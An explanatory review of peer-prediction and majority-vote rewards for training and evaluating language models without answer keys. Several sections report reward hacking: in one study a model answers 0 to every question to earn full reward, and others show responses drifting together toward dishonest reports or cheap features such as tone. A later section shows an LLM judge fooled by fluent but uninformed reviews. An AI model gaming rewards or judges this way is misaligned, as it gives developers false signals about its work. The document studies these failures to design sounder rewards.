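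Liu also compared how well the panel and trained reward models chose among 12 solutions written by one model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the panel's choice was correct 96.6% of the time. Three process reward models scored between 92.8% and 94.6%, less than a majority vote among the 12 solutions (95.2%). AceMath-72B, which scores only whole solutions, reached 95.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the panel's result. On GPQA, the panel scored 35.9% and the three process reward models scored between 26.8% and 32.3%, but the panel's lead over the best of them was not statistically significant.

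This is good evidence that agreement can help select an answer when models can solve the problem. But each panel member was a large model that solved the problem itself, which takes far more compute than running one reward model. The comparison also covered only final answers, so the result doesn't show that agreement can identify a sound reasoning step.

### Tests on questions without a verifier

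Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. None of the rules they tested for combining responses consistently did better than a single response, even with 25 samples from each of the five models. The rules were majority voting, choosing the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence or by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. The questions all had two possible answers and covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events.

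On 35 expert questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the other benchmarks, the opposite answer was right about as often as chance. The Bayesian truth serum compares actual and predicted votes in nearly the same way, so it would probably have given wrong answers higher scores on those expert questions. Training on those scores would then reinforce the errors.

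Some of the tests were almost certain to fail. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was built, which selects for shared mistakes. On the forecasting questions, single responses were right about half the time, so there was little knowledge to combine. The results on common sense are odd. One model's single responses were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answer was right only 38.9% of the time. For that to happen, many of the wrong majorities must have been narrow, yet the majority answer on this benchmark almost never changed with temperature. An error in processing the responses may explain part of the drop.

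The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their questions allow different numbers of wrong answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that err can give many different answers, while those that are correct all give the same one. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every model that errs gives it. Multiple choice can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

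### One update changes every response

In a truthful equilibrium, no participant gains by lying while the others tell the truth. This guarantee offers little protection when responses are sampled from one model during training, because they all come from the same weights. If GRPO reinforces a response that contradicts its own evidence, later responses become more likely to do the same. The model's responses can therefore all change strategy together without any communication between them.

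The subsidy files show what this means for the payments. Suppose that two responses' signals have the same joint probabilities as the two assessors' signals did, and that the model reports "yes" signals honestly but also writes "yes" for a share t of its "no" signals. If the organiser pays 1 for a match, the expected payments are:

one response lies at rate t, its peer is honest: 0.70 − 0.15t

both responses lie at rate t: 0.70 − 0.30t + 0.60t²

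The first payment falls as t rises, so training with a fixed, honest peer pushes the model back towards honesty from any starting point. The second payment falls until t reaches 0.25, then rises to 1.00 when the model always writes "yes". If the model starts by writing "yes" for 10% of its "no" signals, training against its own responses makes it more honest. If it starts at 30%, the same training leads it to write "yes" every time.

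When both responses lie at the same rate t, the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment is 0.195(1 − t)². It always rises as the model becomes more honest, which is a large improvement. But its slope approaches zero as t approaches 1, so a model that always writes "yes" gets no signal to change.

Both responses receive the same reward here, so each small update moves the model in the direction that raises their joint reward. The guarantee that honesty earns the group the highest reward is therefore more relevant than the guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. The first guarantee fails if the model can report an easily detected feature, such as a file's confident tone, which earns 0.40 when every response reports it. Suppose the model reports tone on a random share w of the files and is honest on the rest. The reward is 0.195(1 − w)² + 0.40w², which falls until w reaches about a third and then rises, so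 training will push the model to rely more on tone only if it already does so on more than about a third of the files.

### What learners are known to converge to

A model in training is better described as a learner than as a player who works out the best strategy. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two learners who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. In each round, a learner can report its signal honestly, reverse it, or write "yes" or "no" regardless of the signal. The organiser uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, with the peer's report from the previous round as the comparison.

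Feng and colleagues first prove that having "no regret" isn't enough to ensure that learners are honest. A learning rule has no regret if, in the long run, it earns on average at least as much as the best single strategy would have earned. Two learners can follow a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores their signals and still have no regret.

They then consider rules that choose a strategy using only the total reward each of the four would have earned so far. A rule of this kind must treat the strategies alike apart from their rewards, never prefer one with a lower total, and choose the leader almost surely when its lead is large enough. One example is multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate β, which chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). Under such rules, both learners eventually report honestly or both reverse their signals. The argument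 has three main parts:

1. Always writing "yes" earns 1 whenever the peer writes "yes", but loses 1 in the following round. The total therefore never leaves the range from −1 to 1, and the same is true of always writing "no".
2. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero. If one learner is honest and the other reverses, both tend to lose, until at least one of them changes strategy.
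3. If both are honest or both reverse, both tend to gain, which makes them more likely to continue.

The proof assumes that signal pairs are independent across rounds, that the learners randomise independently, and that each matching pair of signals is more likely than either mismatched pair. A revision in November 2026 added a condition missing from the original theorem. As the leading strategy's lead grows, the probability of choosing another must shrink fast enough for its integral to be finite. Multiplicative weights meets this condition because that probability shrinks exponentially. Without the condition, the probability of the shared strategy still approaches 1, but the learners may never stop occasionally choosing other strategies. The revision also notes that the original simulations used signals that violate the theorem's assumptions, so the simulations don't confirm the theorem.

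This result is encouraging for training because the learners don't need a common prior or any understanding of the payment. Multiplicative weights also resembles a policy-gradient update, because both make a strategy more likely when it earns more. But the theorem doesn't cover GRPO on a language model. Its learners are separate and update on what all four strategies would have earned, while GRPO uses only the scores of the responses it sampled. A language model can also follow far more than four strategies, including reporting tone.

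*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) comes closer to the theory by using separate language models as judges and rewarding them with a version of Kong's determinant. It proves that honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the judges' final strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium. However, judges who share a misconception can score as well as judges who know the answer, so honest judges can still be wrong.

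A simpler precaution is to keep the peers fixed while one model learns. Liu tried this by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on those of its own solutions that matched the consensus of three other models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when the solutions had to match its own majority answer and 5.5 when they had to match the answer key. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the other models' consensus and its own majority worked about equally well, raising accuracy by 8.5 and 9.0 points respectively. Liu ran each version only once, on mathematics problems these models could often solve. Fixed peers prevent the group from drifting together, but the model is still rewarded for learning any mistake the peers share.

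## What happens when models are trained to agree?

A majority-vote reward goes to responses that give the answer most often sampled from the same model. This is the simplest peer score, a reward for matching, with the whole group of samples as the peer. A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets the full reward. Many researchers have trained models this way, and their results show what happens when models are optimised for matching.

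### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
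4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model votes in the next round.

In 2025, this training appeared to produce large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on the science questions of GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, the model's average response was better than the untrained model's majority vote, so the model had done more than learn to copy that vote.

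Some of the improvement probably had little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that it failed for reasons other than difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%, so the model may partly have learned to finish its answers within the limit.

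At the start of training on the AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that one of ten responses is right, two give the same wrong answer, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The repeated wrong answer wins the vote, but the other seven wrong responses still correctly get a reward of zero.

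The 92% makes the method look better than it is, because GRPO reinforces only wrong responses on such a question. Rewards can also be right by luck only when a question has many possible answers. If six of ten responses predict that the apprenticeship subsidy will work and it would in fact fail, all ten rewards are wrong, because the six wrong responses are rewarded and the four correct ones are not.

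### Rising reward and falling accuracy

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported that training models to agree at first works about as well as training on true labels, but that models can then learn to be consistent instead of correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. On three benchmarks, training with the majority-vote reward initially worked about as well as training with the answer key. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, penalty or number of responses mostly changed when this happened. With the most stable settings, it happened after about 1,000 steps.

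In runs of 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 training problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to exploit the reward.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a vote among 16 responses to each question to determine the reward. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question, and its responses earned the full reward.

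Rahman and colleagues print two responses in which the reasoning was still good. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derived the maximum speed of a wheel as τ₀/k. Both then gave 0 as the final answer.

A model can't easily leave this state, because when all its responses agree, their advantages are zero and the majority-vote reward stops changing the model. The Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism would have given these constant answers zero reward.

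### How a question locks into one answer

He and colleagues show what happens to a single question if the majority answer stays the same. Let p be its probability and β the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its current version. If training went all the way to the optimum for the current vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way, so the rise is slower. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues used a related reward for confidence to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

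If two answers start almost level, luck in the first votes can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the odds. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter and the learning rate is small, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Y > d / (σ√η))

Here Y is a standard normal variable, d is the initial difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective learning rate, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one of their examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, cutting the learning rate to a quarter would reduce this to about 15%, which helps the initial favourite even when that answer is wrong.

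In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update to a third answer can also change the gap between the two leaders. Before training three models on multiple-choice questions, Hwang and colleagues measured this effect and predicted which answer would win. Their predictions were better than those of a logistic model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer.

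Any correction therefore has to come early. Yang and colleagues describe one method, TTRL-Guard, that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes.

### How every question drifts to the same answer

Lock-in explains why a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to one question, but not why it would answer 0 to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that affect every question at once, such as a general preference for a certain number. In Ding's model, N problems each have two possible answers, and zᵢ is the log-odds between them on problem i:

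average change in zᵢ per step = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

F is the average push a vote gives towards the leading answer, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. With three responses per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of one answer.

The first term raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely for each problem. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink, because every problem updates the shared parameters. If the most likely answer differs between problems, these updates initially cancel. But any small imbalance grows as long as the probabilities lie between 21% and 79%. With more problems, the probabilities for each one take longer to approach 0 or 1, which gives the imbalance more time to become dominant.

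In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N × log(0.096/F₀) exceeded about 2.6, where N is the number of problems, F₀ is the size of the initial push, and 0.096 is its maximum. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is about 370 problems if the model initially gives each preferred answer a probability of 60%, and about 10,000 if that probability is 75%. A threshold near 370 would explain why He and colleagues saw stable training with 128 problems and failure with 512.

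The direct evidence comes from a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, Ding's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

Ding also tried a bonus for spreading answers evenly across a batch of questions. This stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction, and accuracy still fell. The Dasgupta–Ghosh reward has a similar weakness, since a group can still earn it by reporting a file's tone.

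### When a bonus for rare answers prevents lock-in

Another remedy is to give extra reward for unusual answers to the same question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards useful information, because it treats all minority answers alike and the correct answer is often among them. Its reward includes a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large such a bonus must be to stop the model from converging on a single answer to a question.

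Suppose that the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. In a group of 16 responses, 15 agree and one differs:

reward for each of the 15 = 1 + c × log(16/15)

reward for the one = c × log 16

The dissenting response earns more if c is above 1/log 15, or 0.37. For a group of G responses, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1), so larger groups need a smaller bonus.

This assumes that the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a nearly unanimous group the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up in this way, so it has to be about two to three times as large.

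Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Adding it before the division prevented lock-in and kept more correct answers among the samples. This raised the chance that at least one of 32 responses was right, but lowered the accuracy of a single response. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available, but it can't make that answer the majority.

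### Why many wrong votes do little harm

These accounts make it puzzling that majority voting works as often as it does. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on the whole batch of questions in each update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own votes accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

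Errors that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel, while pushes from correct rewards partly share a direction and add up. Suppose that each of 256 questions contributes a push of length 1. In Qwen3-4B-Base, pushes from true labels had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.022 on questions where the majority was right, so 256 of them would add up to a length of about 41. If 30% of the votes are wrong and each adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors add up to only about 9.

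Wilson and colleagues measured these pushes in five models. Apart from sampling noise, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels. To see when this would fail, they started with rewards from true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of them, either at random or by a shared rule that selected the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. The table gives the estimated cosine between the altered and unaltered updates. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, though sampling error can raise the estimate slightly above 1.

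| Rewards reversed | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors make the update smaller but don't change its direction. If the same number of errors share a cause, the update can point away from the truth.

This result is strong evidence about single updates but weaker evidence about long training, because Wilson and colleagues analysed runs of only about 20 steps on one model. In those runs, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training on true labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes, but to 84.5% after training on true labels. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they had a small component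 in common. Over hundreds of steps, that component could grow into the drift that Ding describes.

### When agreement is a useful reward

The batch explanation fits an odd finding by He and colleagues. They picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong and trained a model to agree with those majorities. The model still improved on other mathematics problems. The explanation also suggests checking whether a model's mistakes on a new task have a common cause. If a model is too optimistic about subsidies in general, its votes on several hundred policy dossiers will all push it the same way, and a larger batch won't help.

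The model's earlier training matters too. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained with majority voting, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without breaking down. Llama-3.2-3B began to benefit after they fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, and benefited more when they had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect.

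Majority voting is therefore most promising for short training on a modest number of questions that the model can often solve and that have many possible wrong answers. It is a poor choice for long training on yes-or-no judgements. No precise rule covers the cases in between, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal framework for deciding when to trust the votes. He et al. propose a trial run of majority voting, because models that last longer under it also gain more from training on true labels. They say that this test needs no labels, but it tracks the accuracy of the rewards, which they define by comparing them with the true rewards.

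### Letting a formal checker decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still takes a vote, but uses it only to choose which answer to check. The most common of eight answers becomes the candidate, and a system based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, tries to verify it. If the verification succeeds, responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only one candidate per question saves computation.

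If the check fails, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to formalise the problem or find a proof. JURY-RL then sets the majority answer aside and rewards each remaining response according to how popular its answer is among the remaining responses. Suppose four responses give the majority answer, two give b, one gives c and one gives d. With the settings of Chen and colleagues, the rewards are −0.0025 for each majority response, +0.086 for each b, and −0.081 for c and for d. The majority answer is barely penalised, and the largest reward goes to the second most popular answer, which is also unverified.

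Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Lean check, but majority vote if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL matched the answer key, but the last row is a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues take the low scores in that row as evidence that rewarding unverified majorities is harmful. But by their formula, this variant gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, because a response with the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the check succeeds. The gap of up to seven points must come from something else, such as differences between training runs or in the implementation. JURY-RL's lead of one to three points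 over majority voting could have the same cause.

The checker also accepts some wrong answers. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. Most of the risk comes from translating a problem into formal language, where a mistake can lead Lean to prove the wrong statement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses a tool to correct answers that are popular but false.

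Both methods need a way to check answers that is independent of the group of responses. Mathematics and programming often provide one. Nobody can write the subsidy's effect on apprenticeships as a theorem for Lean to check, so the reward would again depend on the vote alone.

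## Can these scores tell better text from worse?

A majority vote works only when a program can match the answers, so it can't be used on five one-page assessments of the apprenticeship subsidy. Scores based on shared information can still compare them. Researchers usually test such scores by damaging a text or replacing it with a worse one, then checking whether the score falls. The studies below do this without changing any model's weights.

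### Predicting one review from another

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended peer prediction to free text. Its generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) follows Miller and colleagues, but uses a language model in place of the organiser's knowledge of the prior. The prompt gives the model the role of a paper's second reviewer and includes the first reviewer's text. The first reviewer's score is the log-probability the model then assigns to the second reviewer's actual text.

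The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Let ε be the most that the model's predictions can lose, in average log score, compared with the true probabilities. If the other reviewer is careful and honest, nobody can gain more than ε in expected score by lying or skipping the work. Lu and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

One review can also predict another because the two share a style or both summarise the paper. To reduce this effect, another language model first rewrites every review in a standard format and removes superficial content.

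Lu and colleagues tested GPPM on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They used Llama-2-70B to compute the probabilities. Replacing a conference review with a review of another paper lowered the score in 85% of cases, and deleting every other sentence lowered it in 62%. For the restaurant reviews, which are shorter and more varied, the figures were 67% and 55%. The average falls were statistically significant, but the score is a weak guide to the quality of any single review, since deleting half the sentences of a restaurant review lowered it only 55% of the time.

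### Why a synopsis removes credit for shallow content

A review written from the abstract alone can still help predict another review, for example by showing that the paper is about machine learning. GSPPM, the second mechanism of Lu and colleagues, therefore adds a synopsis, such as the abstract, to the model's prompt. The reviewer then gets credit only for information that improves the prediction when the model already has the synopsis.

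Suppose that the subsidy dossier comes with a one-page summary, and that a peer's assessment makes two points. One is that the scheme starts everywhere on the same day, which is in the summary. The other is that most firms would have hired anyway, which an assessor can learn only from the full dossier. Before reading anything, the expert gives these points probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A shallow assessment raises the first to 0.8, and a careful one also raises the second to 0.5. If the two points are independent, the gains in log-probability are:

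shallow, no summary: log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

careful, no summary: log(0.8/0.2) + log(0.5/0.1) = 3.00

If the expert has already read the summary, the first point starts at 0.8. The shallow assessment then gains nothing and the careful one gains 1.61. The difference is still 1.61, so the summary removes the credit for shallow work without reducing the advantage of careful work.

Lu and colleagues replaced human reviews with ones that GPT-4 had written after reading the paper. Under GPPM, the human review scored 2.9 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5, and scored higher in 56% of cases. Under GSPPM, it scored 5.4 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and scored higher in 66%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the replacements, the human review scored higher in 71% of cases under GPPM and 76% under GSPPM. The comparison assumes that the human reviews were better, which was plausible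 for those models but may not be for current ones.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had warned that assessors can earn more by reporting a feature that everyone sees and that takes little effort to notice. A synopsis removes the reward only for the features it reveals. For example, a paper's abstract reveals its topic, but not that every reviewer will complain about the small number of experiments.

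### Scoring reviews by shared information

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns this approach into a measure for evaluating models. The generative estimator for mutual information (GEM) rewrites the candidate review and a reference review in a standard format, then estimates their PMI. GEM-S does the same with a synopsis in the prompt. The reference doesn't have to be a good review. By the same data-processing argument as before, a candidate whose reviews are a noisier version of another's cannot score more than ε higher than the other in a large enough sample.

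Xu and colleagues first compared the scores with human judgements. Students in a machine-learning course had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and an instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. Without the rewriting step, the correlation was 0.30. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when asked to grade the reviews directly.

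They then altered reviews from the 2023 edition of ICLR. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations. The first three changes should lower it, and the others should not raise it:

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
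| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add the same empty sentences to every review | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The judge was much more sensitive to missing sentences than GEM was. But it scored a fluent review by a model that had seen only the abstract higher than a review by someone who had read the paper. A model trained to score well with this judge could learn to write fluently without reading closely. The synopsis in GEM-S is meant to penalise replacing an informed review with an abstract-only one, and GEM-S penalised this about three times as heavily as GEM did.

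Xu and colleagues also used the scores in a benchmark, GRE-bench, that ranks models by the reviews they write. Within each family, larger models tended to score higher. Several large models of 2024 outscored human reviewers under GEM, and also under GEM-S when the synopsis, which holds what the developer counts as already known, was the abstract. The human reviewers came first when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models had repeated those points, which people tend to leave out.

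A later and broader comparison, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested GEM, GPPM, language-model judges and other measures on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It degraded texts in six ways and tried to inflate their scores in six others, such as making every claim more extreme. The language-model judges again agreed best with human ratings and were again open to manipulation. The most robust measure overall was a new one that splits each text into statements and estimates the information shared at that level, instead of working with tokens or whole responses. However, a measure passes a manipulation test if its score does not rise significantly, so a noisy measure can pass more easily than a precise one.

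### How good are the probabilities?

All of these scores rely on a language model's probabilities, but nobody knows the true probabilities for whole reviews. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested models on simpler material for which human data provide the true values. In one dataset, people read a word and wrote down the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% wrote "push", while "push" made up only 0.05% of responses overall, so the PMI is log(0.94/0.0005), or 7.54. The other two datasets covered emotions in online comments and whether one sentence follows from another.

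Woodrow and Piech asked models to state the probabilities instead of reading them from the output layer. The best rank correlation between the resulting estimates and the true pointwise mutual information (PMI) was 0.78. On two of the three datasets, the main difficulty was estimating the base rate, meaning how common a response is before anyone sees the cue. The ranking errors were systematic, so asking the model repeatedly and averaging its estimates would not remove them.

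Errors in the base rate matter less if a developer compares several candidates with one reference text. The base rate log P(y) is then the same for every candidate and cancels:

PMI(x₁; y) − PMI(x₂; y) = log P(y given x₁) − log P(y given x₂)

The expert may misjudge how common a reference's remarks are, and this error doesn't cancel when candidates have different references. A review may then score well simply because the expert's estimate for its reference was too low.

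### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid token probabilities altogether. They show a language model two responses and ask whether these appear to come from the same source, for example from reviewers of the same paper. Some pairs really do, and others are shuffled. The score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

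A critic that recognises 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7, and guessing gives 0. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the score is a lower bound on a measure of shared information based on total variation, and that the best possible critic gives a score equal to that measure. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, here those of real and shuffled pairs. Robertson and Koyejo call the measure TVD-MI.

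Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is a special case of this score. On the subsidy files, a critic that labels a pair "same file" whenever its two verdicts match would give that label to 70% of real pairs and 50.5% of shuffled ones. Its score is the difference, 0.195, which equals the payment that honest assessors earned. TVD-MI replaces the exact match with a language model's judgement, so it also works for essays.

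Total variation can never exceed 1, whereas Shannon mutual information has no upper limit, which makes large values hard to establish from a sample. Robertson and Koyejo prove a limit for methods that know nothing about the distribution and see only which texts recur. If N pairs of texts contain no repeats, such a method cannot tell a vast range of possible texts from a range of only m = 2kN² equally likely ones, where 1/k is an allowance for bad luck. It therefore cannot safely report more information than the smaller range could contain:

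Shannon information: log m

total variation: 1 − 1/m

With 1,000 pairs and k equal to 20, m is 40 million. The ceiling for Shannon information is then 17.5 nats, and raising it by 10 nats would take about 148 times as many pairs. The ceiling for total variation is already almost 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to GEM or to the same-source critic, because both use a language model that reads the words. The theorem is a reason to prefer a bounded measure, but it doesn't prove that a particular estimate is accurate.

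The experiments covered two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and ICLR reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, some under instructions to be faithful and others under instructions to distort the content or make little effort. Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one distorted or low-effort text, where 0.5 is chance. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on the translation and summarisation datasets, but only 0.54 on reviews.

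The paper's abstract gives 0.70 to 0.77 as the result under attack, but the detailed results give that range for texts nobody had tampered with. The attacks cover only one dataset, summaries of Reddit posts:

| Attack | TVD-MI | GPPM | Judge that sees the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Change the case of every fifth letter | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Insert formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
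| Add a run of X's | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Insert a repeated pattern | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

TVD-MI comes first in every row, even though GPT-4o-mini served as both critic and judge. This is good evidence that the wording of the question matters. But all four attacks slightly raised the raw TVD-MI scores, because adding the same pattern to two texts makes them look more alike. Robertson and Koyejo also did not test a writer who packs a text with details from the source to overlap with other texts.

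A good translation or summary preserves the information in its source, so a measure of shared information should distinguish better ones from worse. TVD-MI was barely better than chance on reviews, which also require judgement. An assessment of the subsidy is probably more like a review than a translation.

### Judges that adjust to one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies peer scores to the judges of a text. A generator answers a question, and three judges, each a different model with about 7 billion parameters, label the answer correct or incorrect. Each judge's score is Kong's determinant payment over eight tasks, summed over the other judges. After each round, the method multiplies a judge's probability of giving a label by an exponential factor that is larger if the label would increase the judge's score. This changes how the judges use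 their probabilities, but not the models themselves.

The paper proves that a judge's regret, its shortfall against the best fixed strategy, grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that the judges start close to honest reporting. This matters because determinant-based scores reward judges who swap "correct" and "incorrect" as much as honest ones. The experiments ran for only ten iterations, so a guarantee about the long run doesn't explain their results.

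The table compares the judges' final majority vote with the best voting baseline and with the most accurate judge before the game. ARC consists of school science questions, and all figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Best single judge | Best baseline vote | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
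| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains over the best baseline range from 3.2 to 10.8 points. On three of the benchmarks, that baseline was worse than the best judge alone, because two weak judges could outvote a strong one. The gains over the best judge range from 1.4 to 8.0 points. On GPQA, the final result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the baselines lets the three judges adjust to one another under a simpler payment, so it is unclear from these experiments how much the determinant contributed.

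The determinant encourages the judges to report what they believe, but the generator's reward depends on their majority label. A prompt tells the generator to write either a correct or an incorrect answer, and it earns a reward if the majority label agrees with that instruction. If the judges share a misconception, the generator does best by writing answers that fit that misconception. The paper treats the judges as independent because they run separately, but Kohli's nine separately run models gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

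### Surprisingly likely answers

In an early experiment, *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the Peer Truth Serum to a single model, without peers or judges. The score divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI of the question and the answer. When asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, a model may favour Amsterdam because the name is so common. Dividing by each name's probability after the bare question mark gives The Hague a better chance.

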